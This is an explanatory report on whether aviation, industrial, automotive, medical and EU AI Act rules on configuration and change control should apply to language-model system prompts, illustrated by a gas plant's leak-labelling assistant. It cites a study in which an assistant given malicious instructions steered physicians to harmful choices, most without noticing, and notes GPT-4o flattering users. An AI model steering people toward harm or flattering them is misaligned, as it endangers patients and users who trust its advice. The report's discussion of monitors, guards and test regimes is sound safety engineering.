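The fourth document is an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are writing it jointly. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for the FAA, gives a publication target of June 2026. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Like DO-178C, the standard will need a regulator's recognition before it matters much in certification.

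The documents differ in the kinds of learning they cover. In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples that include the correct answers. In unsupervised learning, the examples don't include answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions and receives rewards or penalties.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Learning covered | Position on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
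| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Advisory | Supervised, some unsupervised | Left to later issues |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Supervised and unsupervised | Generative AI to follow later |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft | Adds reinforcement learning | In scope |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Supervised only | Apparently outside the first issue |

The entry for the NPA is based on the agency's announcement, reprinted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The entry for Proposed Issue 03 is based on *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters. The last entry is an inference. Suppliers commonly use reinforcement learning late in training language models, and the working group is leaving that technique to a separate report and a second issue.

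Both Issue 02 and the draft of ED-324 also exclude the most critical software. EASA will at first accept supervised learning only up to Level C and unsupervised learning only at Level D. The ED-324 draft, from SAE International and EUROCAE, also stops at Level C and covers only models that do not learn in service. This last condition is meant to keep a component from changing after approval. An archived language model would meet it because its weights stay the same, but an engineer can still change the model's behaviour by editing its prompt.

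### Learning assurance in place of tracing to code

The slides from SAE International and EUROCAE describe the problem that the new aviation documents are meant to solve. Training produces a design that people can't directly understand, and they can't trace its details to the function's requirements as they can with ordinary source code.

The replacement is learning assurance. EASA defines it as the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence in two things. Developers must have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and the resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, including on data it has never seen and in adverse conditions. The evidence comes from three places:

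- **The data.** Developers state what the training and test data must contain, then check that the data are correct, complete and representative.
- **The learning process.** They record how they trained the model and analyse whether small changes, such as a few wrong answers in the training data, would have led to a noticeably different model.
- **The operating domain.** They list the conditions in which the component has to work, with a range for each, and test it across them. The agency calls this list the operational design domain.

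*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 describes the operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor can't trace an output to a rule, but can confirm that the system produced it under conditions the developer had declared and tested.

This works well for a network with one job. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies the approach to PYCASX, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The inputs to such a system are quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can give each one a range. The framework uses tables to define the domain, and the resulting domain was more detailed than the ones others had drawn up for the same use. So developers can disagree about how finely to describe the conditions even for a well-understood task.

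Once the domain has parameters, engineers can measure how well the tests cover it. EASA expects developers to evaluate performance over all pairs of parameters. In a zone of the gas plant with three detectors, each low, high or on bypass, nine well-chosen events can cover every combination of states for each pair of detectors. Covering every combination for all three takes 27 events. The rule for a zone with one detector high and another on bypass involves a pair, so the nine events would test it. Engineers can't measure coverage of operators' notes this way, because a note has no parameters to pair.

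The larger difficulty with language models is that learning assurance relies on the data to specify the task. Suppose the plant had trained its own small model on 5,000 past events, each with the correct label. To raise the threshold from 20% to 25%, an engineer would relabel the affected events, retrain the model and repeat the tests. The new requirement would be visible in the data, and each step would leave a record.

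The supplier of a language model does not choose its training text for a particular task, because the task is specified later, in the prompt. When the engineer raises the threshold by changing a single character, the training data and learning process stay the same, so an assessor who examines them learns nothing about the edit's effect. It is also hard to judge whether the training text represents the plant's events. The text may contain almost nothing about this plant's detectors, yet the model may still label their readings correctly because it has learned from other text about detectors, alarms and numbers. Tests could show that it does, but the assessor cannot use the usual argument from representative training data.

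The testing parts of learning assurance do apply to prompts. The plant can declare an operating domain for the sensor data, set performance targets, check the test data against both, and include unusual and hostile inputs. This would produce a better evaluation suite than most prompts get.

### Configuration management and bought-in models

The new guidance on configuration management is close to the old. Applicants should "apply all configuration management principles to the AI/ML constituent life-cycle data" under Objective CM-01 in Issue 02. The constituent is the model with the ordinary hardware and software immediately around it. The principles EASA lists are identification, versioning, baselining, change control, reproducibility, problem reporting, and archiving and retrieval.

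The agency expects developers to meet the objective by treating the collected data, the training, validation and test sets, and the tools that transformed the data as configuration items. The list does not include prompts, which is unsurprising because the document leaves language models for later. An assessor could still reasonably apply CM-01 to a prompt, because the constituent includes the processing that prepares the model's input. The gas plant's software prepares that input by putting the five lines in front of each event. In its September 2026 discussion paper, EASA again counts configuration control as part of AI assurance and warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates.

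The rules for purchased models would be much harder to meet. Under Issue 02, a developer who buys a trained model can use the supplier's documents as evidence for several of the training objectives. If the documents are not sufficient, the developer has to meet those objectives another way. A company that rents a language model has neither the training data nor the training records.

The developer must also analyse the model functions that the product will not use and prepare to deactivate them. This is manageable if an image model recognises aircraft and birds but the product needs only aircraft, because software can discard the "bird" output. But the plant can't switch off a language model's unused abilities individually, so it could only filter the output. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 allows off-the-shelf language models but strictly limits how critical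 the application may be and requires a careful evaluation of performance.

Issue 02 also has a table of what a developer must do again when reusing an approved model. It covers four kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Example | Objectives on learning | Objectives on implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | A second airport | Most apply again | Nearly all apply again |
| Application | Detecting drones as well as aircraft | All apply again | All apply again |
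| Development environment | A newer version of the training software | All apply again | All apply again |
| Inference platform | A new processor for running the model | Nearly all stay as they were | All apply again |

A prompt edit is not one of the four changes. Adding EVACUATE as a fourth label would resemble a change of application, because the assistant would have a new function. Rewording line 4 would not change the function, training software, site or processor. On a literal reading, the developer would not have to repeat any work, even though the assistant might assign different labels. Until the agency fills this gap, the safest course is to treat every prompt edit as a change of application when deciding what to retest.

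### Rules for plants and road vehicles

In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, an advisory technical report on AI and functional safety for industrial equipment. It sorts AI by how a project uses it and by how well existing safety standards fit the technology.

The first scale has four groups: AI that forms part of a safety function, AI that only helps engineers develop one, AI that can affect one indirectly, and AI that is kept apart so that it can't. If the gas plant's risk assessment relies on the label, the assistant belongs in the first group. If not, it probably belongs in the third, because a wrong label can still delay an operator who would otherwise have acted. The separate trip does not change this unless it covers every hazard the operator might consult the assistant about.

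The second scale has three classes. Developers can build Class I technology to the existing standards. They can't fully do so for Class II, but they can identify the properties that matter and suitable methods for achieving them. For Class III, they can do neither, and the report has no set of requirements. A general language model steered by free text looks like Class III. A developer might argue for Class II if the model had a narrower job, such as extracting a detector number and a status from an operator's note, and ordinary code checked the result and chose the label.

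The intended successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, still in draft, that turns this guidance into requirements. Experts from the committee responsible for IEC 61508 are helping to draft it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 covers AI mainly as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. Voting on the third edition, which brings AI into the standard's scope, closed only in November 2026, so inspectors do not yet have a settled rule for prompts from either document.

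In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is voluntary, and ISO can issue one faster than a full standard. This one covers AI components' safety requirements and data, the argument that the components are safe, and monitoring after release. Its approach suits models trained for a defined function, such as recognising pedestrians. ISO is also revising ISO 26262, but for now carmakers can find detailed guidance on AI in ISO/PAS 8800.

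ISO/PAS 8800 builds on a distinction that is useful for prompts. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the second kind of hazard can escape attention. Its example is a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, the car may offer hands-free driving where the driver still needs to steer.

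The ISO 26262 analysis gave this event no ASIL because the driver remains responsible for the car, so ordinary quality management would be enough. The ISO 21448 analysis gave the same ratings for severity and controllability, but under that standard those ratings call for an assessment of the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm then assume that this risk exceeds the acceptable limit, so their example illustrates the gap between the two analyses but does not measure it.

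Line 5 of the prompt caused a similar failure. The server worked, the software delivered the complete prompt, and the model calculated its scores correctly, but the assistant became worse at recognising a leak. A reviewer who looks only for things that could break might approve such an edit, so it is more useful to ask whether the edit could make the assistant less adequate even when every part works.

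### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is binding law in the European Union and covers AI systems built on any technology, including language models. Its strictest general duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components of critical infrastructure among these systems when their failure could endanger life and health, and the Act includes gas supply as critical infrastructure. Whether the assistant counts as high-risk would depend on what the plant supplies and what the company uses the assistant for. It would be hard to argue that a label operators rely on during leaks is not a safety component.

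These duties were due to apply in August 2026. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Council gave final approval in June to amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

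The amendments also stopped the high-risk duties from applying directly to machinery. Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain that the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation. Until then, manufacturers can follow the standards developed under the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard can't create a protection the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. In a machine with a language model, the prompt would be another possible cause to record. Similarly, EASA has to build the Act's requirements into aviation rules.

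The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must keep technical documentation that describes the system and its versions, the main design choices, any third-party models, the tests and their results, and changes over the system's life. The Act does not list prompts separately, but a provider could hardly explain the design of a language-model system without including the prompt. Zietsman would ask for more, because no instrument sets rules for when a prompt is complete.

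The system must also record events automatically, partly so that investigators can identify situations in which it may have become dangerous. The provider and the user must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The gas plant should keep them much longer, since an investigator may want to compare a leak with one from years earlier.

### When an edit becomes a substantial modification

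The Act controls change mainly through the concept of "substantial modification". A provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into use, and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

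Applied to the gas plant, this might give the following results:

| Change | Foreseen in the first assessment? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold raised from 20% to 25% | Yes, with a range of 10% to 40% | Not substantial |
| Line 4 reworded, and the system still meets its requirements | No | Not substantial |
| Line 4 reworded, and accuracy falls below the declared figure | No | Substantial |
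| New model, which no longer meets the robustness requirement | No | Substantial |
| Assistant also decides when technicians may enter a zone | No | Substantial, because the purpose has changed |

The second and third rows involve the same kind of edit, and only testing can distinguish the two cases. The Act has no rule about retesting after a prompt edit, but a provider who skips the tests can't know whether the edit was substantial. Whether an edit changes the system's purpose also matters more than how much text it changes. The change in the last row might take one added sentence, while a complete rewrite of the prompt could leave both the system's purpose and its compliance unchanged.

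For critical infrastructure, the provider normally carries out the assessment without an outside body. Repeating it is therefore easier than recertifying an aircraft, but the result depends more on the provider's honesty and skill.

A prompt edit can also change who is responsible for the system. A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. If the gas plant bought the assistant from a contractor and a shift supervisor later rewrote line 3, the plant could become the provider. The same applies to a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk, and five lines of text could be enough to do that. A sensible contract would therefore specify who may edit the prompt, and the software should enforce that restriction.

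### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Medical device regulation has the most developed method for approving changes in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer ordinarily needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission, as long as it follows the plan's procedures. The conditions of an approved plan are binding, although the FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, first finalised in December 2024, is not.

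The guidance recommends three parts. The description of modifications specifies what the manufacturer may change. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model where necessary, test the result against fixed criteria and release the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes combined. The device has to keep its intended use. The FDA prefers a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify over a general permission to improve the product.

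These plans were devised mostly for retrained models. A plan might, for example, let the manufacturer of a program that reads X-rays retrain it for images from additional scanners. The plans also suit prompts well, because they do not depend on tracing an edit's effect through code. The regulator approves the kind of edit, the test and the pass mark, and the test result determines whether a particular version may go into service.

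The AI Act allows something similar. The technical documentation it requires includes the changes the provider has determined in advance, and a change foreseen in the first assessment is not a substantial modification. A gas plant in the EU could therefore put such a plan in its documentation. In Britain or the United States, the plant could propose one to its safety assessor, but the assessor would not have to accept it.

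### A change plan for the gas plant's prompt

In outline, the plan for the gas plant might contain the following.

**Permitted changes**

1. The threshold in line 3, from 10% to 40%, after the engineers responsible for the requirement have approved the new value.
2. The word limit in line 5, from 15 to 40.
3. The wording of any line, if the written requirements stay the same.
4. A switch to one named reserve model, which the plant has already tested with the current prompt.

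**Changes that need a full assessment**

1. A new label, or a new use for the labels.
2. Any change to the requirements for bypassed detectors.
3. A new type of detector, or a new source of text in the model's input.
4. Any model other than the current one and the named reserve.

**Protocol for each change**

1. An engineer records the reason for the change and lists the requirements, documents and other prompt lines it might affect.
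2. The plant runs the standing suite of 1,080 events, 40 for each of the 27 situations in a three-detector zone. No event linked to a hazard may go from right to wrong.
3. The plant runs a fresh set of events that call for SHUTDOWN, none of which the prompt's developer has seen. All the labels must be right.
4. The new version runs beside the old one for a week, without showing its labels to operators, and an engineer reviews every event on which the two differ.
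5. A named person approves the release. The previous version stays ready to restore.

**Impact assessment**

1. For each permitted change, the plan describes the worst plausible effect, such as a missed leak after a shorter word limit, and identifies the test that should reveal it.
2. It also considers the permitted changes together, because a new threshold and a new word limit might each pass alone but fail in combination.

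The reserve model in the first list is there in case the supplier gives notice that it is retiring the plant's current model. If the plant has to replace that model within 60 days, it can switch to the reserve, which has already been through most of the work. The reserve will soon be useless unless each approved prompt edit also passes the same tests on it.

The week of parallel running uses the same idea as the "shadow operations" that *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes in Proposed Issue 03. Shadow operations let a developer collect evidence from real conditions before relying on the system. Few events in an ordinary week would involve a leak, so parallel running supplements the test on shutdown events but can't replace it.

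The size of that test depends on how many changes the plan allows. A single version with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting 299 events in a row right. If the plan permits five changes a year and every version is that poor, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 23%

Bringing the yearly figure back to 5% requires limiting each version's chance of passing by luck to about 1%. That takes 459 events, since 0.99<sup>459</sup> is just under 0.01. Five changes would then need 2,295 fresh events, or about 115 hours if an engineer takes three minutes to settle each label. The test would also reject good versions, since one with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would make at least one mistake in 459 events about 37% of the time.

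Gradual decline is a separate risk. If the plan accepts any new version whose overall accuracy is no more than one percentage point below the previous version's, five changes could take the assistant from 95% to 90% without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore compare every version with the one the assessor originally approved.

If each prompt edit required retesting the model, the plant would edit the prompt only to fix faults that matter, and would make several edits together. It would also have a strong reason to move the threshold and the word limit into ordinary code, where an engineer could change either number without retesting the model, as long as the model never receives that number.

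## The case for applying the rules to prompts, and the objections

A change plan like the one for the gas plant could take about 115 hours a year just for labelling test events. Whether five lines of text deserve that much work depends on an argument with four premises:

1. The rules on configuration management and traceability should cover any item whose content can change safety-relevant behaviour.
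2. Prompts are such items.
3. Developers can meet the rules for prompts in a form that still gives assurance, meaning justified confidence that the system is safe enough.
4. No other approach gives equal assurance at lower cost.

If all four are true, the rules should apply to prompts. But the rule about "any item" is too broad, because it would cover a note that an operator types while the system is running, which can change a label and which nobody can review first. The rule is more reasonable if it covers only items whose content is settled before the system runs. An engine controller's correction table is one such item, and DO-178C already controls it. The system prompt would be another, provided that its wording does affect how often the model gives harmful answers.

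### Does the wording change harmful choices?

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. A team led by researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published a study in *Communications Medicine* on 26 September 2026 about whether models obey unsafe instructions. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the team tested 20 models with downloadable weights on 601 cases. The cases included 501 variants of 50 invented templates and 100 cases from a database of hospital records. The models had to choose between potentially harmful and safe actions. In some runs, the prompt included a short reminder to verify or escalate any request that conflicted with safety. The researchers also varied how they framed the instructions and repeated the runs, producing more than 10 million outputs.

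The models made a potentially harmful choice 16.6% of the time without a reminder and 10.1% of the time with one. Nineteen of the 20 models improved.

The wording of a request can also increase harmful decisions. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a paper on supervising clinical language models, cites a result in which prompts that applied social pressure raised the rate from 9.6% to 16%. That result also involved 20 models and more than 10 million scenarios, so it probably comes from the same experiment. If so, the reminders roughly offset the effect of the pressure, although the two pairs of figures may be averages over different conditions.

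The study has several limits. The cases were multiple-choice questions, and the paper explicitly does not estimate the risk from systems in use. The 10 million outputs come from repeating 601 cases under many conditions, so they cover much less of the variety of medicine than 10 million separate cases would. Only 80.4% of the groups of ten identical runs gave the same category of answer every time. One of the 20 models did not improve, so a developer can't assume that a reminder that helps one model will help another.

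The closest equivalent in the gas plant would be a sixth line: "If a note tells you to ignore a high reading, ask for a second check." The study makes it plausible that this line would prevent some wrong labels, but the plant would need its own tests to find out how many.

A second experiment shows how much a model's instructions can affect the decisions of people who use it. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, gave 225 physicians an AI assistant for decisions about patients in neurological intensive care. Each physician unknowingly used the same model under two sets of instructions, one telling it to steer them towards the correct option and the other towards a harmful one. Over 2,485 decisions, the physicians chose the harmful option 2% of the time with the first set and 49% with the second. More experienced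 physicians were not clearly better protected.

Those instructions were malicious, and an ordinary slip in a prompt would rarely do as much damage. But the weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the prompt. An assessor would have little reason to inspect the model in such a system and disregard its prompt.

### Protection that does not depend on the model

Many engineers would accept all this but object that the rules need not cover everything that affects behaviour. If an independent mechanism prevents the harm, the company can concentrate on that mechanism. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that the focus of assurance is moving from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", the opposite of what they think is needed.

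*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how such protection works in a vehicle or robot. In this design, called a Simplex architecture, an AI-based controller does the normal work while a monitor watches for unsafe behaviour. If the monitor detects any, a simpler, verified controller takes over.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a nuclear inspection robot with a protective layer of this sort. The robot slows down when a radiation reading exceeds one threshold, and above a higher threshold it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. In both states it ignores commands from its operator and its navigation software. If a language model planned the route, a bad prompt edit could ruin the inspection, but it couldn't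 make the robot drive on after a reading above the higher threshold.

The protective layer then needs the stricter evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping AI out of such guards, because AI could make their behaviour impossible to verify. It also notes that a guard may restrict the AI so much that it becomes less useful. Participants in an interview study, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), were less strict about what may produce a guard. One advised to "box it in and prove it". Another accepted guards written by AI, provided it was a separate AI system, much as programmers should not be the only people to test their own code.

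This approach works best when engineers can state in code what counts as unsafe. Zheng and colleagues want independent checks on a model's output "wherever correctness can be formally specified". In the gas plant, such checks cover the rules about detectors, which code could apply without the model, but not the operators' notes, where the model is most useful.

### What remains when operators rely on the advice

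The gas plant's hard-wired trip can stop the process whatever the model does, but it can't stop an operator from sending a technician into a zone that the assistant has just labelled LOG. Closing a valve doesn't remove gas that has already escaped, so a technician standing in it would still be exposed.

Bad advice can weaken protection that the plant relies on even against explosions, which the trip does address. In the earlier figures, a leak big enough to explode occurs once in 20 years, and the trip fails to act on one such leak in 100. Suppose the remaining factor of 5 in risk reduction comes from an ordinary gas alarm and an operator who responds correctly to four leaks out of five. The expected rate is then one explosion in 10,000 years, which is the company's target, and the risk assessment reaches it without counting any risk reduction from the assistant.

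Now the assistant labels a share *m* of these leaks LOG. If an operator who would otherwise have responded believes the wrong label half of the time, the chance that the operator fails to respond becomes

*q* = 0.20 + 0.80 × *m* × 0.5

With *m* at 5%, *q* is 0.22 and the plant can expect an explosion about once in 9,100 years, which is a small change. If a bad edit raises *m* to 50%, *q* rises to 0.40 and the plant can expect an explosion once in 5,000 years. The edit nearly doubles the risk, through a component that officially has no safety function.

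The assumption that operators believe half of the wrong labels roughly matches the 49% in the experiment by Barrit and colleagues, but that experiment involved physicians reading persuasive text, so it is only a loose guide to how operators respond to a label. The calculation also leaves out the leaks that an operator would have missed without the assistant. Including them could make the overall effect positive.

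People do not always follow good advice either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* is a randomised trial of a language model that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. It included a review of 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts. The trial's expert panel rated 91.8% of the outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

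Suppose a plant replaced the ordinary alarm with the assistant and relied on the label and the operator to provide the factor of 5. If the label were right for 99% of leaks and operators acted on 77% of correct labels, the same share that followed the clinical advice at least partly, the combination would work for about 76% of leaks and cut the risk by a factor of about 4. Improving the prompt could not raise that factor to 5, because operators would still fail to act on 23% of leaks even if every label were correct.

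Giving the operator a source of information that the model can't influence can reduce some of the remaining risk. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses. In a control room, the simplest version is to show the raw readings beside the label. That makes operators less likely to believe a wrong label, but only if they still look at the readings after months of correct labels. Barrit and colleagues found that 141 of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions when the assistant had the malicious instructions reported nothing unusual about it.

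Independent protection is therefore a good reason to apply less strict rules to a prompt, but the prompt still needs some control unless that protection covers every decision people might consult the assistant about.

### Zietsman's case for certifying the document

Even if a prompt should be controlled, controlling it may not provide any assurance. The fullest reply to this objection comes from Zietsman, who would assess the prompt as a document even though aviation's rules fail for the AI system as a whole.

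DO-178C has long imposed quality criteria on requirements written in ordinary language, so informal wording is not a reason to exempt prompts. Zietsman adds that prompts may need the criteria more, because a programmer may discover that a requirement is vague when trying to code it, whereas a prompt goes straight to the model. For example, a programmer would have had to ask how to label the gas plant zone that had one high reading and a bypassed detector, but the model gives it a label without asking.

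Zietsman also wants each document to state the assumptions it depends on. The example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers can verify that its neural network matches a table of correct manoeuvres, but the result is worth little if the table assumes perfect sensors and the real ones are faulty. Line 4 of the gas-plant prompt has a similar weakness, because it works only if technicians keep the list of bypassed detectors up to date. If they stop, the line becomes unsafe without anyone editing it. Writing this assumption beside the prompt would at least give an auditor something to check.

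The data are less convincing than the argument. Zietsman (2026), in *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, collected 34 AGENTS.md files, which are instructions for AI agents that work on software projects. Three language models graded each file on five points:

- whether it defines a correct result
- whether it gives criteria for judging the output
- whether it sets limits on the task
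- whether it explains how to treat different kinds of data
- whether it requires a check before anyone accepts the output

Each point was worth up to 1, and 37% of the grades were below 2.5 out of 5. The three graders disagreed widely, placing 50%, 47% and 15% of the files below that score. The paper discloses that the file with the highest average was Zietsman's own.

The later paper, from June 2026, adds two points, one for internal consistency and one for stating when the document stops being valid. With a pass mark of 3.5 out of 7, 32 of the 34 files (94%) failed. Zietsman attributes the rise in the failure rate from 37% to the new points and the higher pass mark. Every file scored zero for validity, so a file needed 3.5 of the remaining 6 points to pass. But the same files' average total on the original five points also fell, from 2.81 to 2.02, so some of the increase must come from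 stricter grading.

The zero for validity is the most reliable result, because five graders agreed on it for every file and it is easier to judge whether a document has an expiry condition than whether it defines success. It also fits other evidence that developers seldom record why they edit a prompt or when to review it. However, these files instruct coding agents, and a company might write the prompt for a control room more carefully.

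Zietsman admits that the study is circular, because the person who designed the scale used it to find the gap. The three defences are that the criteria come from established fields, that the result on expiry holds for all five graders, and that the underlying requirements come from aviation. None of these shows that high-scoring files lead to safer behaviour. Zietsman says nobody yet has the data to link scores to failures, and that a complete document cannot constrain what a model does at run time. The narrower claim is that a document with stated limits gives people a reason to review it when those limits are passed.

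Scoring the prompt itself could also lead to worse labels. An engineer could raise the score of the five lines by adding a definition of success, a checking procedure and an expiry date, but all of that text would go to the model with every event. Yang and colleagues found that adding instructions can make a model follow the existing ones less reliably. Keeping the additions in a separate controlled document avoids this, and an assessor would then grade the prompt and that document together.

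### Records that inspire too much confidence

Zietsman concedes that a complete record does not constrain the model. Critics of certifying prompts can object that people may then rely on the record for assurance it does not provide.

Compliance could also give people false confidence in a prompt. Suppose every line in the gas plant's file has a version, an owner, a reason and a list of tests, and two engineers have signed each edit. Even if all of this is accurate, a link between a requirement and a line records only what somebody intended the line to do. A new manager who reads that the plant controls the prompt "in accordance with IEC 61508" might still suggest using the label to justify a cheaper trip, and operators who hear the phrase in training may stop looking at the raw readings.

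The danger of misleading paperwork is greater for prompts than for code. Paperwork for code can also mislead, but the standards connect it to analysis and coverage of the program itself. One participant in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* said assurance methods for AI are two to four steps behind the systems that companies already use. A company can follow such methods perfectly and still miss a fault, as when Anthropic's length limit passed weeks of internal testing.

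Dropping the records would make things worse, because nobody could then tell which prompt the tests covered. Limiting what the company may claim would be better. An assessor can check the statement "Version 7 gave the correct label for 299 unseen shutdown events", and a manager will find it hard to exaggerate. An assessor can also check "Version 7 complies with the configuration management rules", but that statement describes the company's procedures and gives almost no information about leaks. If both statements appear on the same page, with the test result at the top, the record should do more good than harm.

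Developers can therefore usefully meet the rules for prompts only if the records lead to evidence about behaviour, and the objection succeeds where they do not.

### Safety cases

The main alternative to following a list of prescribed activities is a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of claims, arguments that connect them, and evidence such as test results.

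For the gas plant, the top claim might be that the assistant does not raise the expected rate of explosions above one in 10,000 years. The company could divide this into claims that the trip works without the assistant, that wrong labels are rare, and that operators notice most of them. Tests would support the claim about labels, and a simulator trial would support the claim about operators. The company could leave out any activity that doesn't support a claim. For example, it would not have to invent a measure of coverage for prompt lines if nobody could explain what it would show.

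Regulators might also find this approach easier to apply. In *Safety in AI systems*, KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, says regulation should focus on the top-level claims of such an argument. Detailed rules for the lower levels may not suit a particular case and can cause unnecessary expense.

However, a safety case can be as demanding as the older rules. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, acknowledge the view that traditional assurance is slow, costly and an obstacle to innovation, but they propose making the arguments more rigorous. They want each step to be deductive, so that the claim must be true if its supporting claims are. If an argument goes through a list of hazards one at a time, the developer needs evidence that the list is complete. At the gas plant, the developer can provide this for the 27 combinations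 of detector states in a zone, but not for operators' notes. The safety case makes this missing evidence easy to see, though it doesn't solve the problem of free text.

Keeping the case up to date is another burden. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research that found the work largely manual, expensive and error-prone, with impact analyses that tend to be too pessimistic. Their software regenerates part of the argument when certain mathematical checks on the robot give new results, although engineers still have to link the results of other checks by hand. A similar program could update the gas plant's figures after each test run, but someone would still have to decide whether a new figure supports the claim.

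Lee and colleagues point out that a safety case for AI also depends on a fixed configuration, which the owner may not control. After a supplier's update or an unrecorded edit to line 5, the evidence describes a system that no longer exists. A company that chooses a safety case instead of DO-178C's objectives therefore still has to identify the prompt and control changes to it.

### Overarching properties

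Aviation has its own proposal for replacing long lists of objectives. In the late 2010s, a group that included people from the FAA, NASA and industry worked out three "overarching properties" that a developer would have to demonstrate by whatever means suited the product:

- **Intent.** The written description of what the system should do is correct and complete with respect to what people actually want from it.
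- **Correctness.** The system does what the description specifies, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity.** Anything in the system that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Intent, correctness and innocuity suit a prompt better than rules about source code, because none of them depends on how the developer built the system. In the gas plant, nobody had decided how to handle one high reading and a bypassed detector, which was a failure of intent. Correctness means that the assistant gives the right labels, which the plant can test. Innocuity covers everything else the model can do, such as advising an operator to open a vent valve. The plant could argue that the assistant meets this property by pointing to code that lets through only the labels and approved phrases.

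Freedom to choose the evidence makes it harder to agree on what is enough. Under DO-178C, the developer and the assessor start from the same list, and experience with earlier projects helps them judge. With three broad properties and a new kind of component, they would have to negotiate most of the evidence. A large aircraft maker could afford this, but a small plant with one assistant might find a checklist cheaper, even if some of the items were pointless. The approach also doesn't reduce the work of labelling test events, since correctness needs the same tests as before.

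So neither alternative clearly gives equal assurance at lower cost. Both could replace activities that make little sense for a prompt, such as measuring how much of its text the tests have exercised, but not the record of which prompt the evidence is about. The premise that nothing else is as good for the money holds for the rules that require this record and is doubtful for the rest.

### Do slow approvals delay urgent corrections?

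Approving changes also takes time, and a fault may do harm in the meantime. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that developers can change a prompt instantly, unlike code or weights. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users too much, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm "quickly". A full approval process would have removed this speed advantage.

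Fast edits can also be careless. Neumann and colleagues reproduce changes made to the prompt for xAI's Grok in July 2025. On 9 July, developers deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 12 July they added one permitting politically incorrect responses, again if well substantiated, and on 15 July they made further changes. Each edit took effect quickly, but the developers may not have known what any of them would do.

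How much a delay costs depends on how often the system meets the situation in which it fails. A popular chatbot may repeat a fault thousands of times in an hour. In the gas plant, a leak big enough to explode occurs about once in 20 years, so the chance of one during a two-week approval is

14 / (20 × 365) ≈ 0.2%

If an engineer instead rushes out an edit with a hidden fault and nobody notices for a year, the chance of such a leak during that year is about 5%. Waiting is usually the smaller risk when the event is rare and serious.

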